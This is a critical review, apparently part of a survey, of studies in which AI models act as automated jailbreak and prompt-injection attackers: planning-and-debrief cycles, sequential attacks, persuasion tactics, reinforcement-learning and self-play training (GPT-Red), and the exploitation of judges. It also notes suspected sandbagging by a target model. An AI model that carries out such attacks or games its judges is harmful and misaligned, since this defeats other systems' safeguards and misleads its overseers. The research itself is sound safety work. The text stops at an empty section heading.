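Kritz and colleagues combined planning and adaptation in a fixed procedure, which they tested on 200 HarmBench requests in 2025. The attackers were ordinary commercial models that the researchers had persuaded to help. Each cycle has three stages:

1. Planning. The attacker receives the goal and a strategy, or permission to choose its own, and writes a plan that the target doesn't see.
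2. Attack. The attacker holds a conversation of a few turns with the target.
3. Debriefing. A judge reports whether the attack worked and why, and the attacker considers what to change.

A record of the failed cycles stayed in the attacker's context. After the attacker failed ten times with one strategy, the researchers cleared this record and moved on to the next. The first strategy was always the attacker's own choice, and the next eight came from experienced human testers.

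Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 97.5% of the requests against GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more resistant, and the best attacker against it, OpenAI's o3, succeeded on 60.5%. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these rates don't describe current systems.

Kritz and colleagues write that the 97.5% matches expert human testers, for whom Scale AI reports 98%. The difference is one request in 200, but both rates are too close to the maximum to show who is better. The conditions also differed. Up to three people worked on each request for 30 minutes apiece, and other people checked their successes, whereas o3 judged the models'. More importantly, the models' totals include jailbreaks that they found only with strategies from the human testers they are compared with.

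The best evidence in this study that attackers adapt is that, according to the paper, none produced a useful attack in its first cycle. If that means no successes on 200 requests, the true success rate for a first attempt is probably below 1.9%. At that rate, independent attempts would succeed on at most 17% of requests in ten cycles and 82% in 90, the maximum allowed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 97.5%, so its later attempts must have been better than its first.

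Learning from the target is only one possible reason for the improvement. Some attackers backed out at first and resumed after another message from the researchers, so part of the improvement may come from greater willingness. The human strategies could also have raised the success rate of later cycles. The paper also isn't entirely consistent about the first cycle, since it says elsewhere that attackers failed "in most cases", which allows for some successes.

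Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, improved faster from cycle to cycle than other models. This may be because they diagnose failures better, but they were also newer and generally more capable, and they used more computation per message. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran with reasoning on, and running it again with reasoning off would have been a better test.

The human strategies helped most where the attackers' own plans fell short. With them, models without this kind of reasoning also became strong attackers, and the gains were larger against Claude 3.5 Sonnet than against GPT-4o. These models seem to have been better at carrying out a good plan than at devising one. One exception to the pattern is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model that still gained a good deal from the human strategies when it attacked OpenAI's o4-mini. The size of the gains is hard to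 interpret because the human strategies came with up to 80 further cycles. Giving the models the same number of extra cycles with their own strategies would show how much of the gain came from the human strategies.

Kritz and colleagues tested an earlier group of attackers on 50 requests and found that most needed at least six cycles to be useful, with diminishing returns beyond about ten. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best with three turns per conversation and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with six, and both tended to drift away from the goal in longer conversations. The researchers chose the number of turns using requests that also belong to the final set of 200, so the published success rates may be slightly too high.

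### Sequential and independent attempts

The cleanest test of adaptation is in OpenAI's *GPT-Red*, which compared two ways of using the same helpful-only attacker against a GPT-5-series model. The attacker either made independent attempts or made the same number in sequence, seeing the result of each before writing the next. Success rose with the number of attempts in both cases, but the sequential attacker did better, and its lead grew with more attempts.

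The growing lead is what we would expect if the attacker was learning about the target. A difference in general capability can't explain it, because the attacker was the same, and the number of attempts can't explain it either. Growing willingness is also an unlikely explanation, because the attacker was a helpful-only model.

Even with the same number of attempts, the sequential attacker could use more computation, because it had to read a growing record and could reason about each result. It also worked in a richer setting, where it could write and run code. The standard version of this setting can return feedback from judge models and the probabilities that the target assigned to its words, which an ordinary chatbot user wouldn't see. Some of the attacker's advantage may come from these better tools and feedback.

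The task was to make the target break an instruction from its developer, such as to keep a number secret, rather than to obtain harmful help. The paper presents the result only as a graph, so the size of the advantage is hard to state precisely. The experiment is strong evidence that adaptation helps, but weaker evidence about how much it helps an outsider who wants to jailbreak a chatbot.

*GPT-Red* also compares GPT-5.5 with human testers on injections against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to submit a single attack without trying it first, and much better when it could practise on the target. Access to the target therefore helped, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of adapting attacks from the effect of having more attempts.

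An attacker can also carry lessons from one goal to the next. *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) tested an attacker that stores what it has learnt and keeps updating it. On 150 goals against a large Qwen model, the full system succeeded on 90% within 20 attempts per goal, while the best of four reduced versions succeeded on 50%. By 40 attempts, the rates were 93% and 86%. Memory let the attacker succeed in far fewer attempts but raised its final success rate only modestly.

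How the attacker used its memory seems to have mattered more than whether it had one. Within 20 attempts, two of the reduced versions reached only 21% and 25%. According to the paper, they progressed slowly because one refined prompts independently for each goal and the other used stored attacks without guidance. The comparison is fair in the number of attempts at each goal, but that number leaves out the earlier work of gathering lessons from other goals.

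### Diagnosing a failure and writing the next attempt

Adaptation involves working out why an attempt failed and then writing a better one. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, tested these steps separately. Their targets were agents that use software tools in four areas, including telecoms and computer code, and the attacks were either harmful requests or injections. An attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action in a simulated system, which is a more reliable measure than judging text.

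The researchers varied which session diagnosed each failure and which wrote the next attempt. Each task went either to the target, in the same session as the failed attack, or to a separate session of the same model, so general capability was the same in each comparison.

| Who diagnoses the failure | Who writes the next attempt | Harmful requests | Injections | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate session | Separate session | 73.1% | 49.4% | 57.3% |
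| Target | Separate session | 76.0% | 56.8% | 63.2% |
| Target | Target | 53.7% | 42.8% | 46.2% |

The target diagnosed its own failures better than a separate critic did. The target still had its instructions, its tool results and any reasoning it had written, whereas the critic had only what the researchers gave it. The target's advantage was greater for injections, where a failure may depend on something the agent encountered partway through its task.

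To find out whether the target's written reasoning mattered, Kang and colleagues removed it and left the rest of the record in place. The success of later attacks fell in all four tests:

- Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 42% to 25% on harmful requests and from 31% to 17% on injections.
- GPT-5.1 fell from 71% to 65% on harmful requests and from 82% to 67% on injections.

The paper summarises these results as a drop of 6% to 17%, meaning percentage points. In relative terms, Opus 4.7 lost 40% or more of its successes. The missing reasoning was the target's, so the drop doesn't measure the value of the attacker's own reasoning or planning. It shows that better information about a failure leads to better attacks. The result applies less to outside attackers, who often can't see a closed model's reasoning.

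When the target also had to write the next attack, overall success fell by 17 percentage points. Refusals explain much of this drop, as the share of tasks with a refusal rose from 13.9% to 47.8%. But in one set-up, GPT-5.1's success rate on harmful requests fell from 85.5% to 60.6% even though it refused only 3.6% of tasks. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have deliberately written weak attacks (sandbagging), though they don't claim to have shown intent. A simpler possibility is that the target writes worse attacks because its session is full of its own task, while a separate attacker can concentrate on the record of earlier attempts.

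There are several reasons to be cautious about these results. The paper refers readers to supplementary material for the number of tasks and attempts, so the margins of error are unclear. GPT-5.1's rates with its reasoning left in also differ from its rates in the main experiment by about 15 points in each direction, which suggests that the two used different tasks. Finally, the detailed results for harmful requests in telecoms are almost identical to those for another area, workflow, although the paper reports very different average gains for the two.

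A smaller test with GPT-5.5 supports the main finding. In all four settings, attacks again worked best when the target diagnosed the failure and a separate session wrote the next attack. The paper reports that the whole ranking stayed the same, but in three of the settings the target working alone did better than two separate sessions. Letting the target write the attack lowered the score by only 2 to 11 points, compared with 19 to 30 for GPT-5.1. The size of the drop therefore depends heavily on the model, and repeating the experiment with a helpful-only model would show how much of it comes from refusal training.

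## Following instructions, keeping to the role and persuading

Besides planning well, an attacker has to hide its plan from the target, keep to its role, continue until it reaches the goal, and write persuasive messages. These abilities matter most when nothing else keeps the attacker on task, as in the experiment in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026).

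### Four attackers and nine targets

The four attackers were the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 3 Mini and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. Each attacker received a harmful goal and advice on tactics, then talked to each of nine targets for ten turns, without a separate planner or judge to guide it. Each target's context included the whole conversation, so the attacker could build up to its request gradually. Grok 3 drafted the 70 goals, ten in each of seven categories, and the researchers checked them.

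Three judges (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3) scored each reply from 0 to 5, where 5 meant detailed help that a layperson could follow. In the published success rates, a goal counts as reached if at least one reply scored 5.

The overall success rate was 97.14%, meaning 68 of the 70 goals succeeded with at least one pairing of attacker and target. Each goal was tried in 36 pairings of ten turns each, which gave it 360 chances to succeed. Even if each reply had only an independent 1% chance of a top score, the expected rate would be 97%. DeepSeek-V3 gave top-scoring answers for 63 of the goals, while Claude 4 Sonnet did so for only two (2.86%). All four attackers tried every goal on Claude 4 Sonnet, so none of them came close to a 97% success rate against every target.

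The attackers' rates also combine results across targets, because a goal counts if any of the nine targets gave a top-scoring reply. The confidence intervals in the table come from the 2025 preprint by Hagendorff and colleagues, and the last column is the number of refusals divided by the 6,300 replies each attacker received.

| Attacker | Goals reached | Success rate (95% interval) | Average score of all replies | Refusals |
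|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 70 | 90% (81–95%) | 1.85 | 20% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 61 of 70 | 87% (77–93%) | 2.19 | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 of 70 | 71% (60–81%) | 1.70 | 13% |
| Qwen3 235B | 9 of 70 | 13% (7–23%) | 0.55 | 32% |

DeepSeek-R1's lead over Grok 3 Mini is only two goals, which could easily be chance. Qwen3's failure is far too large for that.

The judges agreed well on roughly how harmful a reply was, but less well on its exact score. Their intraclass correlation, which treats close scores as partial agreement, averaged 0.88 out of a possible 1. Cohen's kappa, which in its usual form counts only identical scores as agreement, averaged 0.52. Kappa is more relevant to the success rates, which depend on whether a reply scores exactly 5.

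The researchers also scored 100 randomly chosen replies themselves, and their average scores agreed closely with the judges' (an intraclass correlation of 0.925). Only about 2% to 8% of replies got the top score, depending on the goal's category, so the sample probably included fewer than ten of them. The check is therefore good evidence for the average scores but weak evidence for the success rates. Two of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, were also targets, so they scored some of their own replies.

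### What the controls show

In the first control experiment, the researchers put each goal to the targets directly. No target averaged more than 0.56, and none gave top-scoring answers to more than three of the 70 goals. The attackers' success rates are based on dozens of replies, so it isn't fair to compare them with the results of a single direct request. Average scores are easier to compare because extra attempts don't automatically raise them. Three of the attackers averaged 1.70 or more, even though their conversations included harmless opening turns, so their messages did more than a plain request. Qwen3's average of 0.55 was hardly better than asking outright.

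In the second control, the attacker was DeepSeek-V3, a model that doesn't reason at length before answering. With the same instructions, it averaged 0.89 on a random subset of the goals, and only four of the 900 replies got a top score. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that advanced reasoning is essential for a high success rate.

This goes further than the evidence. DeepSeek built R1 on the same base model as V3, so R1's much higher average does suggest that training in reasoning helped. But V3 also had a higher average than Qwen3, which is a reasoning model. The difference in success rates may also be smaller than it looks. The 900 replies correspond to ten goals, nine targets and ten turns, so four top scores could mean V3 reached as many as four of the ten goals, a success rate of 40% by the measure that gives Qwen3 13%. Reasoning probably makes a good attacker better, but it isn't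 enough on its own.

### How the attackers failed

Qwen3 often revealed its planned questions or persuasion tactics to its target, although its instructions forbade this. This is the clearest failure of instruction-following in the experiment, and it explains why the targets refused Qwen3 more often than any other attacker. It also wasted the main advantage of a reasoning model here, which is that it can plan without the target seeing.

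*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes the same mistake in an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B. In an example from before its attack training, the model surrounded its prompt with comments that revealed its intent, and the target refused. The paper treats this as a failure to keep to the attack strategy. But the prompt itself did little more than rephrase the goal, so it might still have failed if the model had followed instructions better.

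Qwen3 also often misread its objective and tried to prevent a jailbreak instead of carrying one out. It may have lost track of its role, or this could be refusal training in another form, since a model trained to avoid harm might default to defending. Refusal training seems the less likely cause, because Qwen3 models were the only ones that consistently complied with instructions to attack in Rahman and colleagues' experiments. Even the smallest of them averaged a 65% success rate as part of a system that organised the attack. The targets and judges were different, but the contrast suggests that Qwen3 235B failed more from a lack of guidance than from unwillingness to attack.

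Models also lose their roles in conversations unrelated to jailbreaks. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations between pairs of agents, covering three kinds of transaction and one kind of advice. Agents often abandoned their assigned role and mirrored their partner, at rates of up to 70% depending on the model and the subject. Advanced reasoning models did so 32.8% of the time, and more reasoning effort didn't lower the rate. The problem appeared from about seven turns onwards.

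An attacker that mirrors a cautious target would start to advise caution too, much as Qwen3 did. Hagendorff and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Repeating the experiment with a version of Qwen3 that doesn't refuse would be one test. If that model changed sides just as often, refusal training couldn't be the main cause.

DeepSeek-R1 usually stopped seeking harmful details once a jailbreak had worked. Sometimes it recognised what had happened and withdrew, citing ethical or safety concerns. This was a failure of willingness, but it came too late to matter much. Kritz and colleagues saw OpenAI's o3 do something similar. At other times R1 didn't refuse but drifted into the role of an ordinary assistant, summarising the target's answers instead of asking for more.

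Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, often stopped because it treated the information it had as enough. It would thank the target and make no further requests. The researchers had instructed the attackers to keep seeking more detail, so stopping early was a failure to follow instructions. Gemini also seems to have misjudged its own success, because it often stopped before any reply got a top score. In PAIR, the attacker would have received a judge's score showing that it should continue. Gemini provoked the fewest refusals of the four attackers but reached fewer goals than R1 or Grok 3 Mini, so avoiding refusals isn't enough if the attacker stops at a partial answer.

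Grok 3 Mini kept asking for further explanation and practical detail after the target began to comply. It had the highest average score and was the only attacker whose results didn't decline towards the end of the conversation. R1 reached about as many goals, so persistence seems to have affected how much harmful detail an attacker obtained more than whether it succeeded. A success rate that counts only the best reply doesn't capture this difference.

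The researchers drew these explanations from reading the conversations and don't report how often each kind of failure occurred, so we can't say how much Qwen3's success rate would rise if it only stopped revealing its plans.

### Which benchmark scores predict success

Panfilov and colleagues compared the average success rates of their 22 unlocked attackers with the models' scores on several benchmarks, including IFEval, which measures instruction-following. Nearly all the benchmarks correlated strongly with attack success, because a capable model tends to do well at everything. The correlations were highest for the social-science subjects in MMLU-Pro, which in the paper include psychology, philosophy and health, and generally lower for science and engineering. The paper suggests that effective attackers might rely on psychological insight and persuasiveness.

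A small difference between two correlations can't show which kind of knowledge an attacker used, or whether it used either, because the scores are too closely related. Across the 22 attackers, the psychology and physics scores in the paper's appendix have a correlation of 0.94, so a model that knows more psychology than another nearly always knows more physics too. IFEval and total MMLU-Pro scores have a correlation of 0.88.

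The difficulty of the tests could also produce the pattern. Random guessing scores about 11% on MMLU-Pro. Eight of the 22 attackers scored between 8% and 16% in chemistry, so their chemistry scores barely distinguished them. The same eight scored between 21% and 54% in psychology. If these weaker models also differed in attack success, psychology scores would predict the differences better simply because the models could answer more of the psychology questions. Unlocking also changed some technical scores substantially, which probably weakened their correlation with attack success.

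IFEval mostly checks simple requirements in a single answer, while an attacker has to keep a plan secret and stay in its role for many turns. A model could therefore do well on the benchmark and still make Qwen3's mistakes. But the attacks also require output in a fixed format, and Panfilov and colleagues counted an attempt as a failure if the attacker didn't produce it. Some correlation with IFEval is therefore built into the results.

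Researchers could separate these abilities by training copies of one model, each in a single ability, or by comparing many models while statistically controlling for their overall scores. The second approach would produce very uncertain results with only 22 attackers and such closely related scores.

### Persuasion as an explanation

Hagendorff and colleagues attribute their attackers' success to persuasion. They sorted the attackers' messages into ten categories of persuasive tactic and found that the most common were building rapport (85% of messages), educational framing (69%) and hypothetical framing (66%). These percentages only measure how often the attackers used each tactic. To find out whether a tactic worked, the researchers would have to compare messages that used it with similar messages that didn't. The attackers showed little creativity and mostly used tactics that their instructions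 had suggested, which means that much of their persuasion was also instruction-following.

Panfilov and colleagues tested four attack methods. PAP, the one built on persuasion, was the least effective overall but did relatively better against well-defended targets. These results don't show how much persuasion helps, because PAP made each attempt without learning from earlier ones, and that may be why it did worse than PAIR and TAP.

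In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether a persuasive model needs psychological insight. Theory of mind is the ability to understand behaviour in terms of what somebody knows and wants. The researchers focused on what they call planning theory of mind, which is using that understanding to plan what to say.

In one persuasion game, a persuader tries to make a target choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows all nine facts about the proposals' effects, while the target lacks four of them. If the target learns two particular facts, it will choose the persuader's favourite, but if it learns everything, it will choose another proposal. The persuader therefore has to reveal the right facts and hold back others. In the revealed condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and values. In the hidden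 condition, it has to find out by asking.

Three experiments compared OpenAI's o3 with human persuaders. The first target was a program that responded only to relevant facts. The second was a person who had to act on assigned values, and the third was a person acting on their own values. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal. Revealing facts at random would succeed in roughly 7.5% to 10% of games against the program.

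| Target | o3, hidden | o3, revealed | People, hidden | People, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| Person with their own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

When o3 had to discover what the program knew and wanted (the hidden condition), it did no better than chance at persuading it. It asked fewer questions than the human persuaders and revealed about twice as many facts. When the targets were people, o3 was at least as persuasive as the human persuaders, and significantly more persuasive in the revealed condition. In the second experiment, o3's messages in the hidden condition persuaded people 51% of the time. Moore and colleagues calculated that the same messages would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time.

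People were easier targets partly because they volunteered information and would accept a proposal that suited both sides. They almost never chose worse than the program would have, so o3 wasn't simply tricking them. The experiments with people are fairly small. The 94% comes from only 18 games, and the researchers excluded many others because the target's first choice didn't fit its values. o3's poor results against the program might also reflect trouble planning over several steps or working with a partner that offers so little help.

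A language model under attack differs from both the program and a person, so these results don't directly show how jailbreaks work. They do show that persuasiveness isn't a single ability that works equally well on every target. They also weaken the suggestion that good attackers depend on psychological insight. Kritz and colleagues found that o3 was the best attacker against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, yet Moore and colleagues found no evidence that o3 could discover and use what another party was thinking. A strong attacker may succeed through familiar arguments, a lot of information and repeated attempts, without an accurate picture of its target.

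None of these studies tested the effect of persuasion directly by running one attacker on the same goals, with the same number of attempts, and varying only whether its messages used persuasive language. Persuasion is a plausible part of the explanation, but there is no good estimate yet of how much it contributes.

### How much the instructions matter

When Hagendorff and colleagues gave an attacker only a brief order to jailbreak the target, it didn't seem able to. The instructions that worked suggested tactics and explained how to deal with refusals, and the researchers had improved them through extensive testing. This qualifies the claim that reasoning models make jailbreaking accessible to non-experts. The attackers ran without supervision, but they relied on instructions that took expertise to write. Once written, however, such instructions can be reused by others.

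Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) systematically measured the effect of instructions in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They took five sets of instructions from real human red-teaming exercises and had a language model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The same attacker, GLM-4.7-Flash, produced 100 prompts from each version and refined them with PAIR. The researchers ran the prompts against five open models, for 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results.

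| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |
| How specifically they name the risk | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |

Instructions with examples had about 1.65 times the odds of success of those without, the largest difference found. Definitions of harm were associated with a lower success rate. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, while a formal definition may trigger refusals.

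The evidence for these two effects is weaker than you would expect from the number of attacks. The five original texts differed in whether they had examples and definitions, so the researchers were comparing only five texts, and another difference between them could explain the results. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call the evidence observational.

The kind of harm and the level of detail in the instructions were varied deliberately, which makes the evidence stronger. No level of detail worked best for every kind of harm. More specific instructions lowered the success rate from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm and from 19.2% to 15.3% for loss of autonomy. For psychological harm, the rate fell from 20.7% to 16.0% at the middle level of detail, then rose to 22.7% at the most specific.

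Feffer and colleagues conclude that the choice of instructions explains nearly as much of the variation in success as the choice of target. This probably depends on their targets, since all five were open models from two developers. Attack success rates against Hagendorff and colleagues' targets ranged from 3% to 90%, and instructions would hardly explain as much of the variation in a sample like that. The directions of the effects held up better, staying the same when Feffer and colleagues used a leading closed model as the attacker. That change also raised success rates overall.

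Short instructions did well in this study, while a brief order failed in the other. This is probably because Feffer and colleagues refined every prompt with PAIR, which has its own detailed instructions and feeds back the results of each attempt. Their short instructions stated the goal but didn't have to explain how to attack.

Reasoning can make a model more skilful at attacking but also less willing to do it. Feffer and colleagues switched off GLM-4.7-Flash's reasoning while it wrote attacks, because the model refused to write them when reasoning was on.

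### "Alignment regression"

Hagendorff and colleagues conclude more broadly that as models improve at reasoning, they also become better at breaking the safety training of other models. New generations could therefore make earlier ones less safe. The researchers call this alignment regression and warn that successive generations "may, paradoxically, erode rather than strengthen alignment".

Part of this is well supported. The results of Panfilov and colleagues suggest that better attackers put an older model at greater risk if nobody updates its defences.

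The experiment by Hagendorff and colleagues adds little evidence for that trend, however, because it compares four reasoning models from about the same time, plus one model without such reasoning, rather than successive generations of attackers. Qwen3 was a very poor attacker despite being a reasoning model. Hagendorff and colleagues say they document an alignment regression, but their results show only that some reasoning models could jailbreak some of the models in use in 2025.

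The name "alignment regression" is also misleading. When a better attacker appears, the older model's training and behaviour stay the same, but its existing weaknesses become easier to exploit, just as new tools can expose flaws in old software. The name would fit better if newer models were more willing than their predecessors to attack other models. The study doesn't measure this, and DeepSeek-R1's late withdrawals suggest that refusal training still had some effect on the attackers.

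Newer targets were not consistently more or less resistant than older ones, either. Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, gave top-scoring answers for 33% of the goals, compared with 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025. Claude 4 Sonnet, also from 2025, was the most resistant target. Differences between developers' safety training seem to have mattered more than the age of the model.

Hagendorff and colleagues also tested a defense, with DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker. They attached a fixed safety reminder to every message the target received, and the average score fell from 1.84 in the main experiment to 0.86. Only five of 900 messages drew a top-scoring reply, but the test covered just ten goals, so those five replies could still represent up to half the goals. The researchers didn't adapt the attacker's instructions to the reminder or measure how many harmless requests it would make the target refuse.

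A defender of the alignment-regression argument could reply that a few well-protected models don't help much if others remain easy to jailbreak. Somebody who wants a harmful answer can choose the least protected model that knows it, and the 97.14% figure is relevant here because it allows a choice of nine targets. This is a good reason to worry about the least protected models in use, but it doesn't show that the problem grows with each generation. Researchers could test this by keeping the goals, instructions and targets the same, using successive models from one developer as attackers, and recording how often each model agrees to attack and how often it succeeds.

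## Models trained to attack

Most of the attackers described so far were general models following written instructions. Developers can also train a model to attack by rewarding it for attempts that succeed. This makes it a better attacker than you would expect from its general capability, at least on goals like those it trained on. The advantage shrinks on unfamiliar goals. The largest experiment, OpenAI's GPT-Red, mostly concerns prompt injection rather than jailbreaks.

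### Learning from a score

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output and receives a score for it, called the reward. Training then makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For a jailbreak, *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* writes the attacker's objective as

maximise E[S(x, y)]

Here x is a prompt from the attacker, y is the target's reply, S is the judge's score for the reply, and E is the average over many prompts and replies. Training changes only the attacker.

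Several of the recent attackers learn through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares prompts with one another. The attacker writes a group of prompts for the same goal, and the algorithm calculates an advantage for each:

advantage = (prompt's score − group's average score) / group's standard deviation

Training makes prompts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If every prompt in the group gets the same score, no prompt has an advantage and the attacker learns nothing from that group.

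This happens often with a well-defended target, because it refuses nearly everything. If each prompt succeeds with probability p and failures score zero, a group of 64 prompts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^64. That is 47% of groups when one prompt in 100 succeeds, but only 0.6% when one in 10,000 does. At the lower rate, the attacker would need more than 150 groups on average to get one it could learn from. Researchers call this the sparse-reward problem.

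Researchers don't fully understand why reinforcement learning succeeds at jailbreaking when it does, according to *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues, 2026). The paper breaks the method into parts, such as the reward and the set of available actions, to study them separately.

### Checking that an attack is valid

An attacker learns whatever raises its reward, which may not be what the researchers wanted. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that removes the harmful part of a request so that the target will answer it. In the onion soup example, the attacker could ask for a salad recipe instead. The target would comply in full, and a judge that checked only for refusals would count this as a success.

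To prevent this, they multiply two scores between 0 and 1:

reward = bypass score × intent score

The bypass score is 0 if the target refuses, and otherwise depends on how specific and convincing the reply is. The intent score measures how well the reply fulfils the original goal. Suppose the salad recipe scores 0.9 for bypass and 0 for intent. Averaging the scores would give the attacker 0.45 for an attempt that achieved nothing, while multiplying them gives 0. Multiplying removes this shortcut, but an attacker could still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. On 100 replies that people also rated, the intent judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with the human ratings.

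*GPT-Red* uses programs and language models to check attacks, and gives no reward to invalid ones. In the jailbreak tasks, the checks reject a prompt that already contains the forbidden material and only asks the target to translate or reformat it, because the user would learn nothing new from the reply. They also reject prompts that don't resemble a plausible conversation.

Success is easier to check when the attacker's goal is to make another agent take an action. In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) trained an attacker that has no tools to persuade another agent to use its own tools in a prohibited way. The reward depends on whether the agent did so, which can be checked without anyone having to judge a text.

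Attackers can learn to exploit the judge even when it is a program. Some of OpenAI's attackers learned to exploit badly worded rules, so the marking program recorded a violation although the target had arguably done nothing wrong. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) had similar trouble in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* when they trained an attacker for a single goal with a program as the judge. Its attacks were simpler and exploited the program more often. They found no significant examples of this exploitation after they switched to many goals and had a language model judge each one using a separate marking scheme.

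### Why attackers lose variety

Trained attackers tend to settle on one style. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that most of their attacker's questions came to contain the same word. When OpenAI announced *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), it wrote that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced novel attacks that didn't work. The paper attributes this trade-off between success and diversity to overfitting during training.

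A small example shows why the reward leads to this. Suppose one style of attack always works on 60% of goals and another always works on 50%, and the attacker can't tell which goals suit which style. If it uses the first style with probability q, its average reward is

0.6q + 0.5(1 − q)

The success rate with one attempt is highest when q = 1, so training pushes the attacker to use the first style every time. It then succeeds on 60% of goals, and trying again doesn't help. An attacker that used both styles equally would succeed on only 55% of goals with one attempt. But if the styles succeed independently, trying each once would succeed on 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%, of goals. Rewarding single attempts can therefore raise ASR@1 but lower the success rate over several attempts.

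Overfitting to a target has a similar cause. An attacker trained against only one model gets the same reward for exploiting a general weakness as for exploiting a quirk of that model.

One way to keep attacks varied is to penalize the attacker for moving too far from the way it wrote before training. In tests on one goal, *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* found that two of three attackers trained without the penalty ended up producing attacks with almost no variety. Their scores were about as good as those of attackers trained with a moderate penalty, so the success rate alone wouldn't have revealed the problem. When the penalty was too strong, two of three attackers never learned to attack the original target.

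Researchers can also reward variety directly. Padmakumar and colleagues found that this sometimes improved both variety and success on new goals, but it made training unstable, and some runs produced very poor attackers. *Auto-RT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has the attacker explore whole strategies instead of filling in fixed templates.

### Self-play and the training of GPT-Red

OpenAI's approach was to vary the targets. In self-play, the attacker and its targets train at the same time, so an attack that works today may stop working once the targets have learned from it. For injections, each round of GPT-Red's training works as follows:

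1. The system selects a target, a task for it, a goal for the attacker, and a place for the attack, such as the text of an email.
2. The attacker tries out attacks on the target and submits one.
3. The validity checks accept or reject it.
4. The target carries out its task with the attack in place.
5. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works, and the target earns one if it resists and completes its task. Training then updates both.

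The practice attempts in the second step don't count towards the reward, so the attacker benefits from learning to use them well. The same kind of adaptation helped the sequential attacker in the experiment described earlier.

In early trials with a single target, the attacker often ended up using only a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI's researchers also trained an attacker against a target that didn't change. This attacker did better against that target but worse against others, and its attacks were more likely to lose variety. The paper gives no figures for this comparison.

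An attacker trained against many targets has to look for each one's weaknesses, because no single attack is likely to work on all of them. To test this, the researchers trained an early version against nine fixed models and replayed each successful attack on the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, which OpenAI plausibly treats as evidence that the attacker adapts to its target. Here a lack of transfer is a good sign, because an attacker can be effective against many models even if each of its prompts works on only a few.

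Self-play also seemed to build lasting skill. Later versions of the attacker almost always did better than earlier ones against every version of the target. An attacker that had only adapted to the latest target might have become worse against older ones.

GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained against GPT-5.5 and earlier OpenAI models. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent GPT-5 products, and the researchers call it the largest published training run devoted to safety. They also mixed in some of their standard training to preserve abilities such as instruction-following.

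### How well GPT-Red attacks

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people by recreating scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition held in 2025, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red hadn't trained on these scenarios. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human testers. GPT-5.5 without attack training roughly matched the human testers. It did much better once it could practise on the target, but still not as well as GPT-Red.

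GPT-Red's 71-point lead over people therefore reflects both its chance to practise on the target and its special training. GPT-Red still did better than GPT-5.5 after the same number of practice calls, which is better evidence that the training helped. GPT-Red also tended to make more calls, so some of its overall lead came from more search. The researchers add that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never try.

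The second comparison used ten data-theft tasks that weren't part of GPT-Red's training. The target was a coding agent running on GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each had three independent runs, in which they could choose which task to attack next and apply lessons from one task to another. They made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones.

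This is some of the clearest evidence that training adds something beyond general capability. Both attackers had the same starting weights and tools, and the researchers compared them at equal numbers of tokens. GPT-5.5 is an ordinary product with refusal training, so it might have been less willing to attack, but its progress on the easier tasks suggests it generally made real attempts. The main weakness is that there were only ten tasks, so a difference of two or three could depend on which ones OpenAI happened to choose.

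GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals against the real system, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. This shows that its attacks can work outside a test environment, but it is a single case.

### The result against GPT-5.6

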